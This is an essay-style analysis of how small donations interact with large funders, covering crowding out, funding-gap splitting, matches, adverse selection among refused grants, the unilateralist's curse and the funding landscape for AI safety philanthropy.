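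*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) explains why a charity might do this. Many charities set a target for the year and stop raising money once they reach it, even when another dollar of fundraising would bring in several more. A small gift can therefore displace other people's money even when no foundation is involved. Suppose $5,000 arrives unexpectedly and the charity ends its winter appeal early, raising $5,000 less. By Andreoni and Payne's figures, it saves about $900 in fundraising costs and otherwise has the same money as before. The people it would have asked may spend the $5,000 on themselves, but the study didn't track what they did with it.

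A donor shouldn't apply the 73% figure to every charity, because Andreoni and Payne excluded organisations that never reported any fundraising costs, government grants or private donations. A research group that gets all its money from three foundations has no fundraising appeal to cancel, so its f depends on what those foundations do.

Estimates from other countries vary widely. Andreoni reports that a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities found crowding out of nearly 100%, 64% of it due to changes in fundraising. People who gave directly gave more when a charity received a grant, and the losses were in income from events such as gala dinners.

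Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for grants funded by Britain's National Lottery. They compared charities that got a grant with charities that had received similar scores from the judges but got nothing. This is probably the fairest comparison in this area of research, because both groups had wanted the money and had looked about equally deserving. The winners' total income rose, and there were signs that the grants attracted other money. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million, and it lasted well beyond the year of the grant.

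A large gift might attract others for two plausible reasons. First, a new building or programme may be worthless unless the charity raises the whole cost, so nobody wants to give before they know that others will. Fundraisers for such projects often collect about 30% of the money from a few large donors before announcing the campaign. Andreoni cites a field experiment by John List and David Lucking-Reiley, in a university's fundraising campaign, that confirmed his theory of how this seed money works. Second, a large grant can persuade other donors that the charity is good, because they assume the funder checked.

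A $5,000 gift is unlikely to guarantee a new building, and few people will take it as proof of careful research. But a small donor who pays part of a foundation's grant, as Shulman suggested, can benefit from the foundation's reputation, because its name still reassures other donors.

All of these studies measure how other people respond to a large grant, while a small donor needs to know how a large funder responds to small gifts. Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* tested both directions using American tax returns. He found strong evidence that government grants attract private donations, which contradicts Andreoni and Payne's overall result. His estimates suggested that private donations reduce government grants, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. A government department also differs a lot from a foundation whose staff talk to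 the charity every few months. For a particular gift, the funder's stated policy is probably a better guide to f than any of these averages.

### The giver's dilemma

A foundation that wants other people to keep giving has to choose carefully what it does with the money their gifts displace. It faces the giver's dilemma that GiveWell described in 2014, in which two donors each hide their plans, hoping the other will pay.

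Say that Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and the charity can use only $10,000. Both think a dollar given to the charity does three units of good, while a dollar given to their own second choice does two. Neither sees any value in the other's second choice.

| What happens | Good by Alice's values | Good by Bob's values |
|---|---|---|
| Alice fills the gap | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Bob fills the gap | 50,000 | 30,000 |
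| They pay half each | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Both give to their second choice | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Alice and Bob each do best when the other pays. If both wait, the charity may get nothing, which both think is the worst result. GiveWell's ideal was for them to be honest and pay half each.

The dilemma arises because they disagree about what to fund next. If each valued the other's second choice as highly as their own, the first three rows would all be worth 50,000 to both of them, and neither would have a reason to hide anything. Michelle Hutchinson made a similar point in a comment on GiveWell's post, suggesting that donors with similar values could fund the original charity and then choose the next best one together.

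That year, a donor told GiveWell's staff about a planned $1 million gift to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats people for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted on this information, it would have recommended that other donors give $1 million less, and the charity would still have raised $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, the charity would have raised $7.3 million. They agreed on a target of $6.8 million, so half the gift added to the charity's budget and f was 0.5.

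Later that December, GiveWell offered the same terms to anyone who disagreed with its limits. If a donor emailed and GiveWell could verify the gift, it would raise the charity's limit by half the donation when distributing money that people had given it to regrant. GiveWell expected few people to take up the offer. Five long-standing supporters it consulted weren't very worried about losing control of where their money went.

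One commenter on the first post had proposed weighting each side's preferred result by how much money it was contributing. GiveWell planned to direct $3.3 million to the charity, so the compromise would have been about $6.53 million, and the $1 million gift would have added only $230,000. This method leaves very small donors with almost no influence, though it might seem fairer. If the foundation contributes 100 times as much as the donor, about 99% of the gift displaces money the foundation would have given.

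### Shares, matches and ceilings

The simplest remedy is for the large funder to announce its grants first. Good Ventures did this in 2014, before most individuals gave. GiveWell had only roughly estimated what those individuals would give, and it generally recommended round numbers, so a $5,000 gift was very unlikely to change that year's grant. GiveWell also chose not to publish frequent updates on donations, and planned to notify donors only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

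The effect can still appear the following year. GiveWell gave the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which it first recommended in 2011 and which had limited room for more funding by 2013 because of the money it had already received. Under the 2015 policy of splitting, Good Ventures paid half of certain funding gaps regardless of what others gave. Shulman argued in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) that this policy had the same weakness, because a small gift this year reduces what Good Ventures pays later if an unfilled gap carries over to the next year.

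If the whole gap carries over, a $1,000 gift leaves $1,000 less to fill next year, and the foundation pays $500 less. The remaining gap is then $500 smaller, so the foundation pays $250 less the year after, then $125, and so on. Eventually, the gift displaces $1,000 of the foundation's money. If only half of any unfilled gap carries over each year, the foundation eventually saves about $333, so f is about a third. A one-off opportunity, such as a net distribution that can only happen this spring, leaves nothing to carry over. Under this kind of policy, a donor can add more to a charity's work by funding needs that won't still be there next year.

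*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that splitting treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything uncooperative. GiveWell had explained that it couldn't negotiate with thousands of individuals as it could with one large donor, so it chose a share that seemed fair and kept to it. Good Ventures gave up splitting in 2016 and from then on set its giving to GiveWell's top charities as part of its overall budget, without tying the amount to the size of their funding gaps.

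GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016) describes a compromise in which the foundation pays half of a gap, waits to see what individuals give, and then pays part of whatever remains. Suppose the gap is $1 million and individuals give $200,000. If the foundation then pays half of the remaining $300,000, another $5,000 from an individual reduces its second grant by $2,500. After paying the first half, the foundation could instead guarantee that the charity gets at least 80% of the gap. Individual gifts would then displace the foundation's money dollar for dollar until they total $300,000, and not at all beyond that.

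Matching has the opposite effect, because the large funder gives more when other people do. If it adds a dollar for every dollar donated, f is −1 and the formula becomes

2v − s × w

If v, w and s are all 1, the gift is worth 1, the same as if the large funder hadn't responded. The charity gets an extra dollar from the foundation, but some other good project loses it. If s is 0.5 instead, the gift is worth 1.5, because half of the matching money wouldn't otherwise have been spent in time. So matches should appeal most to sceptics who think the foundation's money would go unspent. The match also has to be real, which it isn't if the foundation advertises one but would have given the full amount anyway.

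A funder can create a match without meaning to by limiting its share of an organisation's budget. Suppose a charity can use $2 million and its main funder will pay at most half of whatever it raises:

| Other donors give | Foundation gives | Charity's budget | Another $5,000 gift adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $10,000 |
| $900,000 | $900,000 | $1.8 million | $10,000 |
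| $1.2 million | $800,000 | $2 million | $0 |

In the top two rows, the ceiling keeps the foundation from giving as much as it would like, and each gift allows it to give more. In the bottom row, the charity already has as much as it can use, so the foundation gives $5,000 less. If v and w are 1 and s is 0.5, each dollar given is worth 1.5 in the top two rows, three times the 0.5 it is worth in the bottom row.

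A higher ceiling produces a larger match. A funder willing to provide up to two-thirds of the budget adds $2 for every dollar from others, and one willing to provide up to 80% adds $4. But the match applies only when the ceiling limits the funder's grant, which happens less often as the ceiling rises. If the charity in the table had a funder with an 80% ceiling, further gifts would displace the funder's money once other donors had given just $400,000.

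Open Philanthropy didn't treat half of an organisation's budget as a strict limit on its funding. It was uneasy about being an organisation's only important funder, but it paid more than half of the budget of many groups in effective altruism, and sometimes 95%. At those groups, a small gift probably brought in some extra money from Open Philanthropy, but rarely a full dollar for each dollar given.

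Founders Pledge's *Amplifying donor impact in a post-USAID landscape* describes a more explicit rule, under which the charity's Rapid Response Fund pays the final 30% of a selected project's budget once other donors have covered at least 70%. For a $100,000 project, the first $70,000 brings in another $30,000, or about 43 cents per dollar, if the project reaches the threshold and wouldn't have got that money otherwise. Individual donors also make their commitments conditional, so they are less likely to pay for a project that never gets enough money to start.

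A donor can often find out which kind of gift they are making by asking the charity why its largest funder didn't give more. If the funder has said it would give more once others do, the gift may bring in extra money. If the funder has covered the budget, the gift will probably free some of the funder's money for its next grant, and the donor should judge the gift by what that grant does.

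## Whether the projects large funders leave unfunded are bargains or rejects

A donor can avoid displacing a large funder's money by backing a project the funder hasn't supported. But if the funder looked at the project and turned it down, that is evidence against it. Well-informed funders tend to fund the best projects first, so many of the projects still looking for money will be ones they refused, a problem economists call adverse selection.

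Suppose 100 projects apply to a foundation and 20 of them are good. The staff accept 80% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones:

| | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Accepted | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Refused | 4 | 72 | 5% |

A donor who picks at random from the projects the foundation assessed and refused has about a 5% chance of finding a good one. If the foundation had a rule against funding any of the 100 projects and never assessed them, the chance would be 20%. A donor may not be able to tell the two cases apart, because in both the project has no grant from the foundation.

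If a good project does ten times as much good per dollar as the donor's best alternative and a bad one does none, a gift to a random refused project does about half as much good as the alternative, while a gift to a random barred project does twice as much good as the alternative.

Donors can also check projects themselves. If their check passes 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, 10% of the refused projects that pass will be good, which is just enough to break even before counting the donor's time. A third of the barred projects that pass will be good. These figures assume that the donor and the foundation make independent mistakes. A donor who reads the same proposal and calls the same referees will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the check will be worth less.

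*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) compares the problem to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. If other funders could have paid for a project, your money makes a difference only when all of them decided not to. Stein-Perlman warns that many of the post's points come from reasoning rather than experience, but the arithmetic supports this one. If a second foundation, as reliable as the first, independently refuses the same project, the chance that the project is good falls from 5% to about 1%.

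### Reading the reasons for a refusal

The donor therefore needs to know why the project has no money:

| Why the funder didn't pay | What this suggests about the project |
|---|---|
| The grant was too small to process | Nothing about its quality |
| The funder couldn't decide in time | Little, if the deadline was real |
| The law or the funder's own rules barred it | Nothing about its quality |
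| The funder ran out of money | It may be good, since the funder would have paid |
| The funder feared for its reputation | It may be good, but could embarrass others too |
| The funder has different values | It may be good by the donor's values |
| The funder knew something bad in private | It is probably worse than it looks |
| The funder thought it would do harm | It may be worse than useless |

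Running out of money is the most encouraging of these reasons. If the foundation in the example can afford only half of the 24 projects it approves, the other 12 go unfunded. Probably somewhat less than two-thirds of those 12 are good, since the foundation will fund the projects it is surest about first. A donor who could identify them would still do far better than one choosing among projects nobody had assessed.

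Paperwork can also stop a grant that a funder likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warned that he might not complete some of the recommended grants if they proved too difficult or time-consuming to arrange.

Most applicants to an open round get nothing, for a mixture of reasons. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications. Its author, Scott Alexander, told the other 612 applicants that many of them had great ideas. He had turned some down because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had a conflict of interest or didn't have enough money. Others didn't fit his approach to grantmaking, and a few applicants seemed to him to be suffering from delusions encouraged by chatbots. An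 outside funder helped to pay for a $50,000 grant to a company making lamps that kill airborne germs, because one of the people running it was a friend of Alexander's who had long evaluated applications for the programme. Without that funder, he might have had to turn down a project he wanted to support.

A donor who learns only that Astral Codex Ten turned a project down can't tell which of these reasons applied. If the programme turned down a biology proposal because it lacked the expertise to judge it, the proposal may be a bargain for a donor who is a biologist.

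### Cases from the Long-Term Future Fund

From 2017 onwards, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, many to people and projects in AI safety. Linch Zhang, who assessed applications for the fund, described nine cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). "Longtermist" means concerned with humanity's long-run future. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects that the fund or another central grantmaker had refused.

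One academic proposed what sounded like a new line of safety research. Nobody at the fund knew the field, so Zhang asked around and found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said such work was common there. Another applicant had an impressive proposal and a few endorsements, but the fund's managers couldn't see how the research differed from ordinary work on making AI more capable. A third applicant's proposal sounded promising, but the applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant and hadn't explained why.

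Some of the reasons were about the applicants themselves, and a donor would not have learned them from the applications alone. Zhang looked into rumours about one applicant and found enough to refuse the grant. He gives plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts as examples of evidence that would worry him. In another case, a fellow grantmaker told him of serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field.

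The fund also heard from donors who had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would approve them and thought they could act faster. One of its managers checked and found that the fund had already rejected several of these projects, so the donors had mistaken rejections for delays. The manager doubted that some of the others would have met the fund's bar.

Zhang describes one case in which caution was a mistake. He was looking into minor warning signs in an applicant's history when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and was fairly sure none of his worries had come true.

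It is hard to say how common such cases are. Zhang chose them partly because they involved possible harm, and he changed or merged details to protect the applicants, so outsiders can't check what happened to the projects. He says funders refuse most projects simply because the expected results don't seem worth the cost. He also thinks it is risky to assume that every unfunded project is a reject, because funding in this field is far from efficient.

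### The projects just below the bar

Funders sometimes describe the grants they only just refused. In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised examples of projects it had very narrowly rejected because it lacked the money. A list from the end of 2024 includes both narrow rejections and narrow acceptances. Its nine grants range from $6,000 to $175,000 and total $566,000. The smallest would pay someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs. The largest would fund three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave.

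One reader complained that the Long-Term Future Fund hadn't said which of the nine projects it accepted, and it is hard to guess from the descriptions alone. There may be very little difference between the last project a funder accepts and the first it refuses, although the worked example divides projects into good and bad. If so, a donor who found and funded the first refused project would do almost as much good per dollar as the fund did at the margin. But because the fund had disguised the projects, the only practical way to support them was to give to the fund.

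The Survival and Flourishing Fund names its near misses. Twelve people recommended grants in its main 2025 round, which was expected to distribute $34.92 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) then estimated where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone, using the recommenders' own estimates of the value of extra money:

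| Organisation | Share of an extra $5 million | Share of an extra $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| FAR AI | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Palisade Research | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| Whistleblower Netzwerk | $0 | $300,000 |

For a small donor, this is much better evidence than a general appeal for money, because informed people had compared these organisations with the alternatives and still wanted to give them more. The order in which the organisations would have received the extra money also matters. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received most of its share early, and METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received most of its share later.

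These gaps may have closed since they were estimated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its next main round's recommendations in September 2026 (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*), so a donor should ask an organisation what it has raised before relying on the older estimates.

Projects that no funder has considered are harder to find than those that narrowly missed funding or were refused it. EA Funds argues that donors acting alone are more likely to hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, which tend to need extra money least. It made this argument while raising money for its own fund, but it also accepted that some well-connected donors may find better projects than a fund would recommend.

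Stein-Perlman thinks looking for much better projects is worth far more than making close judgements about projects near a funder's bar. If $5,000 would otherwise do $5,000 worth of good, moving it to a project ten times as effective adds $45,000 worth, while moving it to one 1.5 times as effective adds $2,500 worth. So a donor with 20 hours will often do better to look for people who haven't yet applied anywhere than to reconsider projects a foundation narrowly rejected.

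### Finding out why

The easiest first step is to ask the people running the project where they have applied, which funders turned them down and why, and whether the donor may contact those funders. Zhang notes that other funders often don't think to ask whether the Long-Term Future Fund has already refused a project, and that applicants don't always mention the refusal.

But applicants have an obvious reason to describe their rejections in a favourable light. James Özden, who makes grants to advocacy groups, writes in *What I didn’t expect about being a funder* (2026) that he always seems to hear bad news about organisations from other funders, friends or other charities, rather than from the organisations themselves. Most small donors don't hear this gossip. Larger donors have an advantage because advisers such as Longview offer them access to grantmakers. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating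 through the ECF* says Longview sends some fund reports only to donors, so that it can support confidential projects. A project missing from a funder's public list may therefore already have that funder's money.

A funder may be more willing to answer narrow questions than to explain a refusal. The donor can ask whether the funder's staff assessed the project on its merits, and whether they would be worried if someone else paid for it. Answers such as "We never looked at it" or "We'd be glad to see it funded" would help the donor without revealing anything private about the applicant. If the funder won't comment, that doesn't necessarily mean it thought the project was bad, because it may refuse to discuss any applicant.

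Zhang gives several reasons for this silence. Funders may have learned something in confidence. Writing up refusals takes time, makes enemies and can look like an attack on people with less power. Public criticism might also discourage good applicants, and other funders might copy a highly subjective judgement. If five foundations refuse a project because they all trust the first one's opinion, the donor learns little more than from a single refusal.

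If the funder doesn't comment, an independent reference can help. The donor should look for someone who knows the field but whom the applicant didn't suggest, as Zhang did with the academic's proposal. The donor may learn more from one such conversation than from several hours reading the application.

Applicants sometimes don't learn why funders rejected them. Arkose, which tried to draw experienced professionals into AI safety, applied over a year to all the major funders interested in that kind of work and to several smaller ones. It got little or no feedback and closed in 2025 for lack of money. Arkose had held calls with 311 professionals and reported that 78% of them said the first call had sped up their involvement. A donor might have taken that figure as a sign of a bargain, but the rejections suggest that the funders doubted either the figure or what the extra involvement achieved.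 The donor would have to ask the funders to find out which.

How much a refusal tells the donor also depends on who made it. If a fund's staff accepted good and bad projects at the same rate, its refusals would tell the donor nothing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* explains that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers stepped back when they closed it in 2026, so the Transformative AI Fund has a different team. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that its evaluation of the old fund can't be carried over to the new one. For the same reason, the new fund's refusals shouldn't yet count for as much as the old one's did.

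### The unilateralist's curse

A bad project usually just wastes the donor's money, but some projects do harm. A clumsy campaign can turn politicians against a cause, for example, and a research group can publish something dangerous. When several funders could each pay for such a project, it goes ahead if even one of them misjudges it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful projects too likely to go ahead even if all the funders are well-meaning and unbiased.

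If each of N funders independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one pays for it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 10%, the chance rises quickly:

| Funders who can act alone | Chance that someone pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 14 | 77% |

Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

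Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is that the people who could act should share their evidence and reasoning. This would have helped the donors who thought the Long-Term Future Fund was merely slow, but it doesn't always produce agreement, and sometimes sharing the information could itself do harm.

A second solution is for each funder to demand stronger evidence, because the others may have looked at the project and said no. In the paper's model, the value of projects averages zero with a standard deviation of one, and each funder's estimate has a random error with the same standard deviation. With four funders, each should act only if its estimate is above one, not just above zero. If all four act on any positive estimate, a project whose true value is −1 has about a 50% chance of being funded by at least one of them. The higher threshold reduces this to about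 9%. A project with a true value of +1 still has a 94% chance of being funded, so the extra caution rarely blocks a project this good.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the unilateralist's curse does not automatically affect every agent. Funders who allow for their own and one another's fallibility can avoid much of it.

The third remedy is for funders to defer to the group even when they privately disagree. They might hold a vote, follow an existing institution or ask themselves how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

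Deference can also stop good projects. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a principle of conformity might not, historically, have done more good than harm. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the curse could be real even if people used to be too obedient for other reasons.

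### One large funder or several

An adviser to major donors argued in 2026 that new AI fortunes should create several rivals to Coefficient Giving rather than make it larger. The unilateralist's curse might seem to count against this, since one funder with a 10% error rate makes fewer harmful grants than ten such funders acting alone. But he expected fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, and thought that a handful who compared notes would hardly be acting unilaterally. He also thought that a lone funder would have no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

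Having few funders gives little protection by itself, since there would still be a 77% chance that at least one of fourteen funders acting alone backs the harmful project. If three funders share their assessments and agree to follow the majority, the chance that they back it is 2.8%, compared with 10% for one funder and 27% for three acting alone. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. The adviser admitted that new foundations might hire people with the same views, in which case three funders would be little better than one.

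He was also wrong to claim that none of the original paper's remedies gives power to a single decision-maker, since one of its illustrations lets only the tallest person who could act decide for everyone. This removes the group's bias towards action, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own errors, which is the adviser's main worry. He disclosed a conflict of interest, as he runs an advisory business and a small fund that could gain from a less concentrated field.

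Majority rule is less attractive for unusual projects that could do a lot of good and little harm. If each of three funders has a 30% chance of recognising such a project, it has a 66% chance of being funded when they act alone and a 22% chance when they follow the majority.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on Zhang's post. A commenter from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, compared grantmaking to investing in start-ups, where one enormous success can make up for 99 failures. His start-up, Manifold, had looked dubious when it applied to Astral Codex Ten, and two other funders had turned it down, but Alexander backed it. Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a harmful grant can do much more damage than the loss of the money granted.

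The Manifund commenter replied with two invented sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding them all does 600 units of net good. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. He thought the first set was closer to reality, because it seemed to him that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. Neither commenter had data on this.

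A donor with $5,000 can seldom launch a harmful project alone, because most projects need more than that. The unilateralist's curse matters more for someone who wins a $100,000 lottery or provides the first few thousand dollars that let a new group start. These donors can reasonably back a project that others have overlooked if the worst likely outcome is a wasted grant. If a funder has refused the project for fear of harm, they should hear that funder's reasons before giving, and should usually hold back if most of the informed people they ask share the fear.

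## AI safety: who pays, and which gifts large funders cannot make

A refusal hurts an applicant less when there are other funders to try. AI safety has only a few large ones, and Coefficient Giving probably gives more than all the others combined.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, AI security and building up the field. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

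| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50 million | About $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million | $20–40 million, partly for other causes |
| Future of Life Institute | About $30 million | No forecast |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million |

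The 2025 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is Longview's own and also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million of grants that year, of which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million as AI work. If the Future of Life Institute's endowment is several hundred million dollars, as reported, it paid out only a small part of it. Most of the other figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), and some are little more than guesses. For example, the bulletin's forecast for Longview doubles the rise in the total on Longview's website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026.

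Two smaller funds pool money from many donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, set up in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, has raised $30 million in three years, or about $10 million a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds has now replaced, came to about $3 million a year, according to the bulletin.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest to compare with the others. It has committed $25 billion without saying over what period. That would be $2.5 billion a year over ten years, or $500 million a year over fifty, shared with medicine and other causes. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes an initial $50 million of grants, including $40.5 million for 208 American community organisations, and a commitment to another $50 million in 2026. This is ordinary community philanthropy, which does little for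 AI safety. The bulletin's $250 million figure is a guess at how much of the foundation's planned $1 billion of giving in 2026 will go to a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money in 2025, counting the funders in the table and the two smaller funds. Its share would fall to about 56% in 2026 if the forecasts are right and the funders without forecasts repeat their earlier giving. In 2026 it approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about as much as all the other funders listed here together gave in 2025.

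These shares depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they gave $450–750 million to AI safety and security in 2024, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million was between a fifth and two-fifths. The estimate may use a broader definition than the table does, or the table may miss many smaller donors.

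The funders' fortunes may also fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI. Forbes India valued Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in the AI company Anthropic at about $500 million in November 2025, only about 2% of their reported wealth. But if AI companies crashed, other technology shares would probably fall too. A small donor whose savings don't depend on technology would then be more useful, provided AI safety still mattered as much after a crash.

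### The claim that outside donors can do two to five times better

In October 2025, a few weeks before it took its current name, Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. If that is right, donors can do much better than they would by following Shulman's suggestion, which was to match the large funder's cost-effectiveness by asking it to cut its own grants.

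Coefficient Giving gives four reasons for other donors to fund AI safety. First, Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities, including grants to some conservative groups that work on AI policy. Second, many organisations need several funders, especially in politics, where a right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors. Third, other donors can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. Fourth, the field has too little money for the size of the risk.

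The last reason can't explain the ratio, because a shortage of money across the whole field would also make an extra dollar from Good Ventures worth more.

The need for several funders explains part of it. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give about a dollar more. As with other matches, Good Ventures takes that dollar from another grant. If its marginal dollar does 1 unit of good and a dollar at the matched organisation does v, the outside donor's dollar does 2v − 1. That is twice as good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar if v is 1.5, and five times as good if v is 3. For the outside gift to do more good than Good Ventures' marginal dollar, the organisation must already be better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, which is possible if the organisation's limit on any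 one funder has kept Good Ventures from giving as much as it would like.

For a group that Good Ventures won't fund, there is no match, so v itself has to be between 2 and 5. An estimate from around the start of 2025 suggests this is plausible. Under that estimate, groups outside Good Ventures' scope could apply for only about a quarter of the field's money, and they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round. But the estimate was also a judgement by someone inside the field, and its range overlaps with only the lower part of Coefficient Giving's.

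These gaps persist because few other donors are both large enough to replace Good Ventures and willing to fund what it avoids. Staff time is another limit. In a discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving said it had closed an open call for proposals because its staff were busy recruiting founders for projects that nobody had proposed. It also expects to keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones.

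Coefficient Giving has an interest in making the claim. It advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and used the post to invite others who give at least $250,000 a year. Attracting such donors is a large part of its strategy. In 2025, it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, and it chose its new name partly to reflect this strategy. But in the post it also recommends two independent advisers, Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and admits that Good Ventures' marginal grants are worse than those it can offer other donors.

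The claim is believable for a donor who gets this advice, but Coefficient Giving published no estimates for individual projects, so outsiders can't check the range. The claim also predates the rapid growth of 2026. Good Ventures' marginal dollar has probably become less valuable as its spending has risen, which makes it easier to beat, but other funders have also grown and may have filled some of the gaps.

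### Gifts that are closed or costly to a large funder

US tax law creates one of the clearest gaps. Most charities are 501(c)(3) organisations. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but the organisations can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post addressed to individual donors, points out that most private foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching schemes can't give much to 501(c)(4) groups.

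The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is one such group. It spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for it that year, so some large donors do pay for this work. Coefficient Giving gave $3 million to another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in August 2024.

Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, so they cost the donor more than gifts of the same size to a research charity. *Stop donating to AI safety research* considers a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity. Under rules that took effect in 2026, the first 0.5% of income given, here $25,000, earns no deduction, and the other $975,000 saves at most 35% in tax, or $341,250. The gift therefore costs the donor at least $658,750. If the donor gives that sum to a 501(c)(4) instead, the group has to do about 1.5 times as much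 good per dollar to match the research charity. For someone who earns $100,000, gives $5,000 and pays tax at 22%, the deduction saves at most $990, and the group has to do about 1.25 times as much good per dollar.

Gifts to candidates are harder still for large funders. Foundations can't make them, and an individual can give a candidate at most $7,000. A donor with $5,000 can therefore give a candidate nearly three-quarters as much as a billionaire. In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Stein-Perlman wrote that some gifts to politicians and political action committees (PACs, which raise money for elections) seemed five times as effective as the best 501(c)(4)s, but he didn't publish a calculation. He offered to advise US permanent residents with at least $20,000 to give. These gifts are on the public record, which can hurt the candidate. Carrick Flynn,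 who worked on AI policy and pandemics, lost a congressional primary in Oregon in 2022 after Bankman-Fried backed him, and *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that this support almost certainly hurt his chances.

METR, which tests AI systems, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without weakening its claim to judge OpenAI's models independently. Good Ventures has a milder version of this problem because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and Tuna told Forbes India that this was partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. Unlike these funders, a donor with no money in AI companies can support METR without creating such a conflict, though it would take many gifts of $5,000 to make much difference to METR's independence.

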